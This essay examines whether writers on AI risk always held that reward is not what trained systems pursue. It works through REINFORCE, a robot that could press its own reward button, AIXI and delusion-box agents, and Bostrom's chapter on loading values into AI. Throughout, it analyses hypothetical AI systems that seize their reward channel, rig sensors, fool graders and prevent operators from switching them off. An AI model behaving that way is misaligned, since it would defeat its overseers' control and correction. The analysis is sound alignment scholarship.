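# Did Writers on AI Risk Always Hold That Reward Is Not the Optimization Target?

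## What the claim says and how a text could support it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system's behaviour is scored with a number called the reward, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such training does not by itself produce a system that wants reward. Chris van Merwijk replied, in the forum archive *All of Chris van Merwijk's Comments + Replies*, that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) already contained the basic point. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner said that founding texts had assumed the opposite, and gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as the leading case ("x-risk" means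 existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future).

The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects how much support one old story of AI catastrophe needs. In that story, a machine takes control of its own reward signal and then removes anyone who might take back control. Researchers call seizing the reward signal "wireheading", after experiments with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. The story needs little further support if trained systems pursue reward by their nature. Otherwise, anyone who tells it has to explain how the system came to care about reward, and a writer who dropped the premise but kept the conclusion should have said so.

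### What reward does in training

The trained system, called the policy, is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Today it is usually a neural network, which contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training changes. In most reinforcement learning, the policy gives each available action a probability, and the action is drawn at random according to those probabilities.

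Policy gradient methods work on those probabilities directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of them under the name REINFORCE. After each trial the algorithm applies this rule:

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the step size. The baseline is a reference level, such as a running average of recent rewards. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The update therefore makes that action more likely in similar situations when the reward exceeds the baseline and less likely when it falls short.

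Reward enters the rule in one place, as a multiplier. In the standard set-up, the policy never receives the reward as an input. The reward comes after the action, and only the learning algorithm uses it. Turner's 2024 essay therefore describes reward as a control on the strength of parameter updates. This is slightly loose, as he acknowledges in a footnote, because the multiplier in the modern method PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the "advantage", an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. The difference matters little here. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* described PPO as a small variation on REINFORCE, with implementation changes that help a great deal in practice.

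Williams also proved that, on average, the rule's update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that it points in the direction of steepest increase if all parameters share one learning rate. This result concerns only the direction of the next step. It does not show that training will reach the highest expected reward, or describe what the network computes if it does. Williams also assumed that all of the learner's exploration comes from randomness in its own output, so the algorithm gets almost no information about actions the policy almost never takes.

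The episodic version, for tasks with many steps, multiplies the summed gradients of every action by a single reward that arrives at the end. In a successful episode, that reward reinforces a useless detour as much as the steps that mattered. The effects of detours tend to average out over many episodes, but a single episode gives the algorithm no way to distinguish them from useful steps.

### A robot, a bin and a button

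Turner's 2022 essay describes such a case, in which an AI that puts rubbish in a bin might instead go for the button that delivers its reward.

Suppose a robot faces the same choice over and over. Binning the rubbish brings reward 1. Pressing its own reward button brings reward 10. The robot presses with probability p, and its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of pressing, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Expected reward is

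10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

so the more the robot presses, the more reward it collects. To find how hard training pushes it that way, take the slope of expected reward with respect to the log-odds. As the log-odds rise, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), and the slope is therefore 9p(1 − p).

The update rule gives the same figure. For a two-action unit of this type, Williams's formula makes the gradient of the log-probability 1 − p after a press and −p after a binning. With a baseline of zero, a press contributes 10(1 − p) and happens with probability p, while a binning contributes −p and happens with probability 1 − p. The average is therefore 10p(1 − p) − p(1 − p), or 9p(1 − p). Any other fixed baseline would cancel out of the average.

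At p = 0.5 the slope is 2.25. At p = one in a million it is about 0.000009, or 250,000 times smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, a robot that started at even odds and followed the average push would press 99 per cent of the time after about 120 updates. If it started at one in a million, it would need about 1.1 million updates just to reach even odds.

The second case is in fact less smooth than that. Training doesn't push a real robot towards the button until the robot happens to press it, and the chance of that happening at least once in 100,000 trials is about one in ten. The first press would raise p from one in a million to about 2.7 in a million. An engineer who stops training after 100,000 trials will most likely have a robot that bins rubbish and has never pressed the button, although the button offered ten times as much reward throughout.

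But the slope is positive everywhere between zero and one, so given enough trials this robot ends up at the button, and nothing in REINFORCE prevents it. The robot avoids the button only because it rarely explores there and training stops in time.

A planning agent facing the same choice uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. If its model includes the button and its score is predicted reward, it compares 10 with 1 and presses on the first trial, without having to stumble on the button first. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximizing planner that no computer could run in full, but denies that AIXI has much bearing on systems people will train. Planning alone doesn't give an agent this reason to press. A planner that scores actions by the predicted amount of rubbish in the bin, rather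 than by reward, has no such reason.

Other methods keep a table of estimated values and are proven to converge on the best possible policy. The robot's table has two entries, one for each action. Once the robot has tried both, the entries are 1 and 10, and a robot that then follows the table presses. Convergence proofs for learning by trial generally assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner objects that no real machine could do so, since one that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. That seems right for a robot acting in the real world, but less obviously so for a system that trains in simulation, where a fatal mistake only means a restart.

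So whether a reinforcement learner will press the button depends on the algorithm and, for policy gradient methods, also on what the system tried during training.

### Optimized by, optimizing for, optimal for

Much of the disagreement comes from sentences such as "the agent maximizes reward", which can mean at least three things.

A policy is *optimized by* reward if a training algorithm used reward to shape it. That is true of every policy that reinforcement learning produces. A policy is *optimal for* reward if no other policy would collect more in the situations under discussion. And a policy is *optimizing for* reward if it picks its actions because they lead to reward, and would pick others if reward lay elsewhere. The robots come apart on all of these:

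| Robot | Optimized by reward | Optimal for reward | Optimizing for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, pressing starts at one in a million, training stops early | Yes | No | No |
| Policy gradient, pressing starts at even odds | Yes | Nearly | This choice alone cannot settle it |
| Planner that scores actions by predicted reward | Needs no reward training | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the hardest to interpret. Its robot presses the button nearly every time, so an observer would naturally describe it as hungry for reward. But if somebody disconnects the button and puts up a sign saying so, this robot keeps pressing until further training gradually removes the habit, because it has only one parameter and no input for signs. The planner reads the sign, predicts no reward from pressing, and goes back to the rubbish. A large network might behave like either robot, and we could not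 tell which from its training score.

Turner's term "reward optimizer" is close in meaning to "optimizing for", but it is defined by behaviour. It covers a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, whether or not anything inside it represents reward. The robot's choice does not quite test this, because binning rubbish also earns reward. A proper test would offer a choice between binning rubbish for no reward and pressing the button for reward, and would repeat the offer in other rooms with other buttons. The term also does not cover specification gaming, in which a system scores well through an unintended solution without interfering with the reward signal. A robot that hides rubbish under the rug because its camera cannot see there has gamed the specification, but this is poor evidence that it would press the button.

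The distinction was in print before 2022. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik (2019) distinguished being "optimised" from "optimising". Manufacturers heavily optimise bottle caps, but bottle caps don't pursue any goal. Evolution selected humans for replication, but humans mostly care about things like families and legacies rather than replication itself. Mikulik's machine learning example is an agent rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, where the exit door is always red during training. In new mazes with blue exits and scattered red objects, the agent may still find the exit, break down and walk into walls, or go competently to the red objects. An agent that goes to the red objects could have earned the maximum reward in every training maze without ever having reward or the exit as its goal.

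Mikulik went on to argue that reward *cannot* be the policy's objective, because the policy has no direct access to it when it acts. This goes too far, because people pursue many things they can't directly access, such as a good name after death, by acting on beliefs about what brings those things about. Similarly, a policy that has learned how its own training works could act on beliefs about what will score well, even if reward is not among its inputs. The lack of access therefore shows that a policy need not pursue reward, but leaves open whether some policies will.

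### Three claims under one title

Turner's essay sets out two senses in which reward is not the target, and Turner later counted a third claim that runs through it (and still defends all three, though with less confidence in the prediction than in 2022). They need different evidence:

1. Reward is not by definition what a trained system pursues.
2. A reward function is not a statement of goals.
3. Trained systems will not in fact mainly pursue reward.

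The claim about definitions is the easiest to establish, and the update rule is nearly enough to establish it. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy with no tendency to seek reward, as in the example of the rubbish-binning robot, so "trained with reward" cannot mean "pursues reward".

The claim about goals concerns what a reward function is. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them. The robot's rewards look like such a ranking, with pressing ten times as good as binning, but the same rewards produced one robot that bins and another that presses, depending on where p began. Turner concludes that reward is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement, which builds habits of thought into a network. A further reason is that designers often reward things they do not value. They may give the robot a small reward for each step towards the bin, to speed up learning,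 without caring about steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix goals people hold for their own sake with goals that are only means to something else. They object that reward expresses human goals badly, which is a weaker claim than Turner's, that expressing goals is not its function at all.

Much of this claim is about words. A writer can call reward the "objective" of the training algorithm and still agree entirely about what the algorithm does to the network. Van Merwijk asked Turner what difference the word made, once both sides accepted that reward acts only by reinforcing computations already in the model. Turner thinks the word misleads readers, and he may be right, but using it does not by itself contradict the claim about definitions.

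The claim that trained systems will not mainly pursue reward is a prediction, and careful definitions alone cannot establish it. The word "mainly" matters because Turner expected capable systems to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward.

If the prediction is true, the claim about definitions must be true as well, since systems that do not pursue reward cannot be pursuing it by definition. But the claim about definitions can be true even if the prediction is false, and much of the later dispute is about this possibility. A writer can accept all of Williams's mathematics, agree that reward only reinforces and that a trained network might end up with any of many goals, and still expect trained systems to pursue reward in practice. Over thousands of different tasks, a love of binning rubbish helps in a few, while the habit of working out what will score well helps in all. That habit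 also earns more reward than honest devotion to the task whenever the person or program giving the scores makes a mistake. The selection argument is that training favours whatever gets high reward, so it will tend to produce systems that aim at reward.

Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it, and that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as an empty floor. The evolutionary example does show that the selection argument is not a proof. Turner's second point holds as long as reward and task coincide throughout training. If they diverge, because the model can fool a grader or reach a reward button during training, selection is no longer neutral between them. How often that happens, and whether a network learns the general concept of reward before other goals become established, are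 empirical questions on which people who agree about the definition can reasonably disagree.

### What would count as having always held it

Twenty years of books, papers and forum comments contain sentences that seem to support either side. Four questions help sort them.

An author may have stated the point, implied it, or only reported later having understood it. Mikulik stated it plainly in a 2019 essay, writing that it is not in general true "that the policy of an RL agent is optimising ...". At least one author therefore held the claim about definitions three years before Turner's 2022 essay. An implication is harder to judge. It counts only if the author's argument would make no sense without the point, and merely being compatible with the point is not enough. Later reports are weaker evidence still. In a reply to Turner's 2024 essay, one commenter recalled hearing people explain policy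 gradients in person, from 2016 on, as giving more weight to well-rewarded behaviour and less to the rest. There is no reason to doubt the memory, but someone can describe the update correctly and never draw the conclusion about goals. Turner, for example, finished a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory while still believing that reward was the target.

Whether a claim about reward is correct depends on which algorithm the author meant. "A reinforcement learner will seize its reward signal" is true of a planner that scores actions by predicted reward and knows how to reach the signal, but it is unsupported as a general statement about policy gradient methods. Turner's essay has carried a note since September 2023 that limits it to those methods. An author who wrote about ideal planners in 2011 was not making a mistake about PPO, which did not exist until 2017. The criticism is fairer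 if the author went on to apply the conclusion to all reinforcement learning. The word "agent" can also be ambiguous, because it may refer to the training process or to the trained network. Williams wrote that the objective of "the reinforcement learning system" is to find the parameters with the highest expected reward. This describes the search that training carries out and leaves open what the trained network pursues. Many sentences about agents that maximize reward can be read the same way.

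To see whether an argument for danger depended on the view that reward is the optimization target, one can remove that view and check what remains. A prediction that a machine will kill people to guard its reward button fails if the machine doesn't particularly want reward. But if the argument is that a machine with almost any goal would want money, computers and freedom from interference, removing a careless remark about reward from the same chapter doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

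An author has made an unacknowledged concession only if an earlier statement contradicts the view in a later text and the author has not admitted the change. An early text that doesn't discuss the subject doesn't contradict the later view. If the later view is narrower or clearer but the earlier text already allowed it, the change is a refinement. Turner acknowledged changing views, admitting the former belief in the 2022 essay and adding in the 2024 essay that it had misdirected thousands of hours of work.

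"Always held" then means that the author stated the point, or needed it, in a dated text from before July 2022, and did not contradict it in other texts from that period. Both this claim and the opposite charge, that an author rewrote history, have to be checked separately for each person. Mikulik's sentence shows what Mikulik thought in 2019 but is very little evidence of what Bostrom thought in 2014. The 2024 essay's warning against "revisionism" is in a footnote on a related question, whether people had always placed the real danger in systems deliberately trained or prompted to act as agents, rather than in simply making models larger. An author could have rewritten history on that question but not on reward.

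## Technical papers on reinforcement learners, 2011 to 2016

Early technical writing about reward and AI risk was mostly about ideal agents that nobody could build, modeled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) described an agent that operates in cycles. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. Hutter wrote that the agent's goal "should be to maximize received rewards". His reason was practical, since people will one day be the environment that such an agent deals with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

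### Why AIXI would take the reward channel

AIXI starts without knowing how its environment works. It considers every computer program that would have produced its inputs so far, given its own actions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. For every possible plan, AIXI averages the total future reward those programs would deliver, and it takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although other agents can do better than AIXI in some environments.

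REINFORCE uses reward only to adjust the network after it has acted. AIXI chooses actions by comparing their predicted rewards, and it follows in a few steps that the agent would seize the reward channel.

Suppose an operator types in a reward whenever the agent does its task well. AIXI's history fits both a program in which reward follows good work and one in which reward is whatever number comes down the keyboard's wire. If the operator mistakenly rewards bad work, the evidence favours the second program. Under that program, AIXI would get the maximum reward in every later cycle by taking control of the wire, and good work could not earn more. Keeping the operator away from the keyboard would protect that reward, and AIXI's formula gives no weight to the task itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers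 of advanced AI, argued early on that AIXI would control its reward channel, as the reference entry *Delusion Box* records.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012), who invented AIXI, thought it would probably not hack its reward system, because doing so would lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run. But he also referred readers to a paper that argued otherwise, and called the question of how AIXI would behave in society "essentially unexplored terrain".

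### From AIXI to reinforcement learning in general

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, made the much broader claim that reinforcement learning, when used "in the real world", can "define" only agents that aim to maximize expected reward. Since people have other goals, Dewey expected general AI built this way to work against them. Dewey proposed instead a "value learner", an agent that does not know at the outset what it should value and treats its observations as evidence about it.

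Taken literally, Dewey's sentence is the opposite of the claim that reward is not by definition what a trained system pursues. Theorists who worked in Hutter's framework used reinforcement learning to specify an agent, which they defined as whatever maximizes the reward in an equation. If "define" is read in that sense, the sentence is close to a truism, and it is right about AIXI. It is wrong about reinforcement learning as a whole, because it leaves out networks that reward has shaped but that choose their actions on some other basis. REINFORCE, which can produce such networks, was nineteen years old by then. The phrase "in the real world" also makes it difficult to read Dewey as speaking only of ideal agents.

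The paper to which Hutter referred readers dealt with the ideal case in more detail. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four AIXI-like agents access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. The agents differ mainly in how they score what happens:

| Agent | What raises its score | Does it keep using the box? |
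|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward in its input | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | No |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau worked out when the box becomes irresistible. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box being real, and let r be the reward it expects if the box is real and it leaves the box alone. Setting the box to output 1 for ever is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent gets full reward if there is no box. The first figure overtakes the second when

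P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work therefore uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that expects nine-tenths needs to be about 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument requires. A policy gradient learner keeps no estimate of P, and it may stop exploring before it finds the box.

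The goal-seeking agent is more instructive because it receives no reward. Its designers give it a goal from the start, but the test for success depends only on its observations, so an agent that can fake those observations can pass without achieving the goal. The prediction-seeking agent feeds itself inputs that it can easily predict. Ring and Orseau therefore found a problem with planning towards any score that depends only on inputs, and reward is one such score.

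They then put the agent's own program inside the environment, where other things could alter it. In the simplest version, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that sets the box to output zero. The original agent sets the box to 1 and collects full reward for as long as its program survives, and nothing afterwards. Maximizing reward and staying intact then require exactly the same actions. This is a good answer to Hutter's doubt, because if hacking the reward system leads to an early death, a far-sighted agent will hack it and also take care not to die. Ring and Orseau noted that, unlike a human drug user, this agent can still reason and learn about the world. Such an agent has a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off, which makes its self-delusion a danger to other people.

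Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most fell short of proofs. They extended their conclusion only to real-world reinforcement learners that were "optimal" and had access to a delusion box. A trained network can be far from optimal for reward, like the robot that never finds its button.

### Two footnotes from MIRI

Writers at MIRI discussed these results, mostly in footnotes. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) built their main argument around a "Golem Genie", an all-powerful being that demands a set of moral principles and then enforces them literally throughout the universe. The danger is that the principles people manage to write down may differ from what they care about. If told to maximize pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that replay a single pleasant experience forever.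 If told to minimize suffering, it would probably find a painless way to kill everyone.

In footnote 3, on the first page, Muehlhauser and Helm explained that by an AI's goal system they meant that of a future system with a utility function over states of affairs in the world, not that of "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". They wrote that a reinforcement learning agent might wirehead, citing one paper by Dewey and another by Ring and Orseau. They also wrote that such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. In footnote 5 they added that, according to the same two papers, reinforcement learners cannot have goals about the world.

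Footnote 3 is wrong as a description of the systems that existed in 2012. One can defend Dewey's sentence as a remark about how theorists specify ideal agents, but "today's" agents included policy gradient learners, and nothing about those learners makes reward their only goal. Footnote 5 is even further from Turner's later view, since Turner expects reward to build up concerns with things in the world. So on the claim about definitions, Muehlhauser and Helm did assume what Turner says early writers assumed.

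Muehlhauser and Helm's case for the genie's danger does not need the assumption in footnote 3, though, because they had set reinforcement learners aside and argued about a different kind of machine. They also imagined a machine whose designers have written reward signals into its utility function, as one possible definition of pleasure. To maximize those signals, the machine covers its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds and runs each one's signal as high as it will go. This example could mislead a reader who is skimming for evidence, because the machine maximizes reward signals but has not been trained with reward.

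Three years later Nate Soares, also of MIRI, was less explicit about which machines he meant. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) began with evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not come to abhor contraceptives. In the same way, a machine could understand what its makers intended and have no motive to do it. In footnote 3, Soares considered training a system with a reward signal that the user controls. Soares wrote that such a system, if intelligent enough, "behaves as intended only until it can gain decisive control over its reward channel", and cited chapter 12 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

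For Soares, natural selection stood for the designers, and the lesson was about their intentions. A machine that seizes its reward channel also ignores its designers' intentions, so the footnote is consistent with the opening. The two passages would conflict if evolution stood for training by reward, as it later did for Mikulik and Turner, because Soares would then have had no reason to expect a reward-trained machine to pursue reward.

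The system that Soares describes in the main text builds a causal model of its universe, rates the outcomes it could bring about and takes the action with the best-rated outcome. If the ratings come from observed reward, this is a planning agent that scores actions by predicted reward, and the footnote is correct about it. But Soares wrote of "reinforcement learning techniques" without limiting the claim to such agents, and as a general claim the footnote has the same fault as Dewey's sentence.

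The paper contains an example that might have prompted the doubt. Soares retold the parable of a program that was supposed to learn to spot tanks hidden among trees. The pictures without tanks were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, so the program learned to recognize brightness. Soares took this as a warning about teaching values through labelled examples, because the system might come to value human-shaped things that proclaim happiness. The same reasoning suggests that a learner trained with reward might come to value something that merely went along with reward in training, but Soares did not draw that conclusion in the paper. The passage on evolution does not count as an early statement of that conclusion either, since its argument does not depend on it.

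Soares's case for danger also survives without the footnote, because it rests on how hard it is to specify human values. Soares used the footnote to explain why researchers should work on learning values from labelled outcomes instead of simply training a system with reward. If reward-trained systems need not seek reward, that explanation fails, and the choice needs another justification. The tank parable could perhaps have provided one, since it gives reason to distrust any training signal. But the belief about reward did influence which research looked promising in these papers.

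### Dissent at the time

Some people outside MIRI questioned the wireheading story. Brian Tomasik (2014) argued that wireheading might be uncommon, for different reasons in different kinds of agent. He thought simple reinforcement learners would not know how to fake their reward. They might do it by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb, but then they would get stuck and achieve little of importance. More sophisticated agents, with goals about the outside world, would know how to do it but refuse. They would judge any change to their own code by the values they had before it, and by those values, faking success would mean giving up on real success.

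The first half of this comes close to the point about exploration in policy gradient methods. The second half disagrees with Muehlhauser and Helm less than it seems to. They also exempted agents that value states of the world, and Tomasik accepted that an agent with the goal of maximizing its *reported* reward would rewrite its code to report the maximum. He differed from them over which kind of agent people were likely to build. He was tentative about this because he had heard of real AI systems that had wireheaded, and he still thought that specifying an AI's goals was extremely difficult.

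Neither side described the intermediate case well, in which an agent plans ahead but judges its plans by a *learned* estimate of future reward. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, pointed out that the estimate and the reward can differ, especially for plans unlike anything the agent has tried. In his example, a person refuses an addictive drug for fear of addiction. The drug would be rewarding, but the person acts on their estimate, which counts against taking it. Byrnes nevertheless cited Dewey's paper as evidence that people already knew in 2011 what was wrong with relying on reward to give AI good motives. That seems fair as long as the lesson is that a simple reward will not reliably produce good motives, which can be true whether or not the agent wants reward.

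In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, from about 2016, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore accused defenders of doom scenarios of changing their story under pressure. They would describe a machine that pursues power as a means to its goals. When Loosemore proposed an easy fix, such as a top-level goal that limits how far the machine can pursue such means, they would reply that reinforcement learning might control the machine, so no programmer would get to write that goal. Loosemore called the manoeuvre "utterly universal" and said that Dewey, for one, had used it at a 2014 symposium.

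If Loosemore's account is accurate, reinforcement learning mattered more in conversation than in print. But the evidence is thin, consisting of Loosemore's memory of discussions with opponents, which one commenter said came down to two conversations. In print, by contrast, Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly excluded reinforcement learners from their argument. The reply that Loosemore reported also requires only that nobody writes the machine's goals by hand, which Turner would accept. It does not require the machine to want reward. Elsewhere in the essay, Loosemore did accuse the same people of imagining a machine that games its own reward function. The main example was a passage in which Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy, warned that a capable enough reinforcement learner could set its reward sensor to the maximum and then avoid being shut down.

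A commenter who signed as gjm looked for texts that expected dangerous AI to be a reinforcement learner and could not find any. Karnofsky's post treated reinforcement learners as one possible worry among others. MIRI's technical agenda mentioned reinforcement learning only as something that might form part of an AI, and gjm reported the same of every passage listed under the term in the index of Bostrom's book. Another commenter thought that the argument for AI risk did not depend on how the machine worked, and that reinforcement learners were "an illustrative example instead of as a foundation". That description fits both MIRI papers. But gjm could easily have missed a footnote about the goals of reinforcement learners, since that was not what gjm was looking for. It is also a little odd that gjm found so little through Bostrom's index, because Soares had cited the book for the claim that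 a reward-trained system would take over its reward channel.

Loosemore's main argument was that reinforcement learning could never scale, because it would need every molecule in the universe to match the intelligence of Winnie the Pooh. That argument has held up poorly. Byrnes noted that by 2025 reinforcement learning was already adding to what language models could do.

### Wireheading as a design problem

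Theorists in Hutter's tradition concluded that a better agent design was needed. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) began with an agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. They wrote that a moderately intelligent agent would try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one would alter its sensors to report the maximum reward. Hutter had thought in 2012 that AIXI would probably not do this, and the 2016 paper does not cite that judgement. The change made the danger look greater, but it was modest, since Hutter had pointed to Ring and Orseau when he gave his 2012 opinion.

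Everitt and Hutter's abstract refers to reinforcement learning agents in general, but their formal definition covers only agents that take the action with the highest predicted reward. They wanted to keep the convenience of reward, which lets people steer a system by approving or disapproving, without building an agent that maximizes it. In their design, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to score highly on that function.

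This is not enough by itself, because an agent can tamper with evidence. Suppose the chess agent can bring about either a neutral position or a lost one. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct view, that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the view that losing is worth 1. On both views, the neutral position is worth 0. An unconstrained agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. Only the second view is consistent with a reward of 1 for a lost position, so the agent foresees that it will become certain that losing is good, and it values the plan at 1.

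Everitt and Hutter prevented this with a constraint. For any state, their agent predicts both the reward it will see and the reward it believes the true utility function would give. These predictions agree when the sensors are accurate. With a rigged sensor, the agent is sure it will see 1 but unsure whether the true utility function would give 1, and the constraint forbids any action that might lead to such a mismatch. The agent then has to value the lost position by its current beliefs, as 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral one. They proved that an agent under this constraint doesn't use the observed reward in its calculation, but only for an agent that acts once and receives one reward.

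Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with twenty states, combining five situations with four sensor settings. The ordinary agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the maximum, while the constrained agent kept to its permitted actions, which in most runs led only to states with accurate sensors. The ordinary agent's choice is no evidence about what training produces, because Everitt and Hutter had programmed it to pick the highest predicted reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) continued this kind of work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, designing a variant of AIXI that eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, and so has no incentive to seek power there.

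By 2016, Everitt and Hutter had given a precise account of a system that learns from reward without having reward as its target. They believed that such a system would need a special design, but Turner argued in 2022 that ordinary training might produce one.

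## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the 2024 dispute over it

Soares's 2015 footnote about systems that seize their reward channel referred readers to chapter 12 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). There Bostrom discussed what he called the value-loading problem, which is how to give a machine a human value as a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake. A machine can't have happiness as a goal until it can grasp what happiness is, and by then it may already have other goals and resist the change. Programmers can't type the goal in either, because no programming language has a term for happiness, and they would ultimately have to define it in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. Bostrom compared eight techniques for loading values, including reinforcement learning.

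### What Bostrom wrote

The discussion takes up two paragraphs on pages 188 and 189 of the first edition. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning studies how agents can learn to maximize some form of cumulative reward. The algorithm often builds an evaluation function, which assigns values to states, actions in those states, or whole policies. His example was a backgammon program that learns by improving its ratings of board positions. Bostrom denied that such a program is learning what to value, because it improves only its estimate of instrumental value, meaning how useful each position is for getting reward later. He wrote that "insofar as" the agent can be described as having a final goal, that goal never changes and is "to maximize future reward".

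Temporal difference learning, the usual method for such programs, shows what he meant. The program corrects its rating of a position after every move:

new rating = old rating + learning rate × (reward + discount × rating of the next position − old rating)

The discount is a number at or just below 1, and a lower discount makes distant reward count for less. Say a win earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount is 1. If the program rates its position at 0.5 and then reaches one that it rates at 0.6, the old position's rating rises to 0.51. Over many games, the wins at the end gradually affect the ratings of earlier positions, and the program picks whichever move leads to the best-rated position. Bostrom was right about this program, because its ratings keep changing but are always forecasts of the same thing.

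He then pointed out that reward reaches the agent as a particular kind of input. If the agent's model of the world is good enough for it to see that it could produce that input directly, it will probably do so. This is called wireheading.

That step depends heavily on whether the agent has a model of its surroundings and what the model covers. Suppose a lever beside the board gives a reward of 1 for every pull, and a pull uses up one move. With a discount of 0.99, a program that wins every 50-move game can expect about 1.5 from playing on, measured from the start of a game. Pulling the lever for ever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A program that acts only on ratings learned from experience doesn't calculate this total. If its rating for the lever starts at 0, it plays on, and at a learning rate of 0.1 it would have to pull the lever by accident about nine times before that rating overtook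 the one for playing. A program that predicts the lever's rewards from a model of the room, and adds them up, pulls it on the first move. Bostrom's prediction was about agents with such a model. Backgammon is an odd example to introduce that prediction with, because the program's model covers only the board.

In the next paragraph he allowed that reinforcement learning could still have a place in a safe AI, as long as it served a motivation system that was not built around maximizing reward. Designers would then have to load the values by some other means. In the summary table on page 207, Bostrom wrote more bluntly that the methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", that such a system tends to wirehead as it becomes more intelligent, and that reinforcement learning therefore "looks unpromising".

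The best evidence of what Bostrom believed is in endnote 9, on pages 290 and 291. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, defines the field by the problem it addresses, so any method that solves the problem well counts. Bostrom said his own remarks covered only methods whose agents can be thought of as having the final goal of maximizing reward. He explained that an agent with a very different goal might be good at imitating a reward-seeker in many situations, and could then do well on reinforcement learning problems without any tendency to wirehead.

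That is the claim about definitions, published eight years before Turner's 2022 essay. But Bostrom did not think the exception mattered much. He ended the note by saying that his remarks applied to "most of the methods actually used" by researchers.

Bostrom claimed more here than he had shown. It is reasonable to think of the backgammon program as wanting to win, but that description alone doesn't imply that it would wirehead. We can also think of a thermostat as wanting its sensor to read 20 degrees, and nobody expects it to tamper with the sensor to get that reading. To predict wireheading, Bostrom needed agents that would go on choosing actions by predicted reward after they understood where the reward came from. A planner that scores actions by predicted reward would do that, but a policy gradient learner might not.

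### Evolution and human values in the same chapter

In the section just before the one on reinforcement learning, Bostrom discussed evolution. He began with the hopeful point that evolution has produced an organism with human values at least once. He then gave two objections. An evolutionary search keeps whatever passes a test, and something can pass without being what the designers wanted. The search might also create and discard a great many minds that can suffer, a harm he called "mind crime".

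Bostrom did not suggest anywhere in this section that an evolved machine would want to pass the test. The hopeful opening even relies on the opposite, since natural selection tested for reproduction and produced creatures who care about much else. Yet a page later he described training by reward as producing a machine that wants reward, and he did not explain the difference. He probably pictured a reinforcement learner as a machine with a built-in reward-forecaster that it uses to pick its actions, whereas an evolved design could work in any way. That would fit the backgammon program but not REINFORCE, which needs no forecaster and, rather like evolution, makes whatever scored well more common.

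The section after the one on reinforcement learning discusses how people acquire values. Bostrom suggested that people start life with a few simple preferences and dispositions to acquire more through experience, for instance by coming to prefer things that their culture rewards. In his example, Harry has acquired a new final value through experience, Sally's well-being, but if the two had never met he might have fallen in love with someone else. Bostrom also warned that a machine with a poor copy of the human mechanism might generalize differently from people and so acquire final goals that nobody intended.

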